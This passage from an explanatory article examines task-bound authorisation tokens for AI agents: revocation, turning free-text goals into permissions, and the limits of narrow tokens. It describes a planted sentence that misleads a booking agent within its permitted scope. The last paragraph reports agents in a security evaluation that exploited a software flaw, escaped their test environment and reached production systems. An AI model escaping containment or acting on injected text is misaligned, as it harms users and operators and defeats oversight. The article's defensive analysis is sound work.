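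Revocation has the fewest proposed solutions. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, an OpenID standard, lets one company notify another when it ends a session or a credential changes. Kasselman and colleagues want recipients of these notices to stop using the affected tokens immediately. In the Lisbon chain, this would work only if the loyalty company subscribed to notices from the right company and could match them to the tokens it had issued.

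### A purpose written in free text

Even a perfect task token would depend on somebody's interpretation of the task. Users state their goals in ordinary language, such as "Sort out my trip, the conference has moved to April". A server can check whether a token covers `cancel` for reservation 4417, but not whether cancelling that reservation is part of sorting out the trip.

The goal first has to be translated into permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen while the agent plans its work, but their draft doesn't specify how. In practice, the agent's language model will often do it. If the model's plan calls for cancelling all the user's reservations, the authorisation server may issue a short-lived token with a valid signature for exactly that.

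Including the original goal in the token doesn't help the server much, because no service can compare a call with a paragraph of prose. AGNTCY therefore treats the goal as context for the person who approves a step. The reasons that AIP requires have the same limit. A second language model could judge whether the call fits the goal, although the same planted text might mislead both models.

Splitting the goal into steps makes the translation easier to check. The user can't easily judge a list of 15 permissions at the start, but can judge a single step such as "cancel the hotel in March, no refund". However, each such step adds a prompt, so a trip with ten of them would bring back consent fatigue.

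### A narrow token in the hands of a misled agent

A task token does not stop the kind of deception in the hotel room example. If a planted sentence leads the airline's agent to conclude that the direct flight is full, the agent can spend the approved 12,000 miles on a flight with an eleven-hour stopover, and the loyalty company has no reason to refuse.

Prakash lists this kind of misuse, within the permitted scope, among the threats that AIP does not address. The narrow token still helps, since the planted text can't make the agent spend 50,000 miles or open the user's calendar. How much it helps depends on the worst thing the agent can do within the task. An agent that can only search for flights can do very little harm, but one with permission to delete a particular database can destroy all its data at once.

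Some agents may get around token checks entirely. AGNTCY begins its case for task-bound authority with an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents had to solve a benchmark. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw, escaped from their test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems in search of anything that would help. AGNTCY blames authority that belongs to the agent instead of the task, which explains only part of what happened. Task-bound tokens would have made any credentials the agents found along the way less useful, but an agent that gets in through a software flaw doesn't need a token there.
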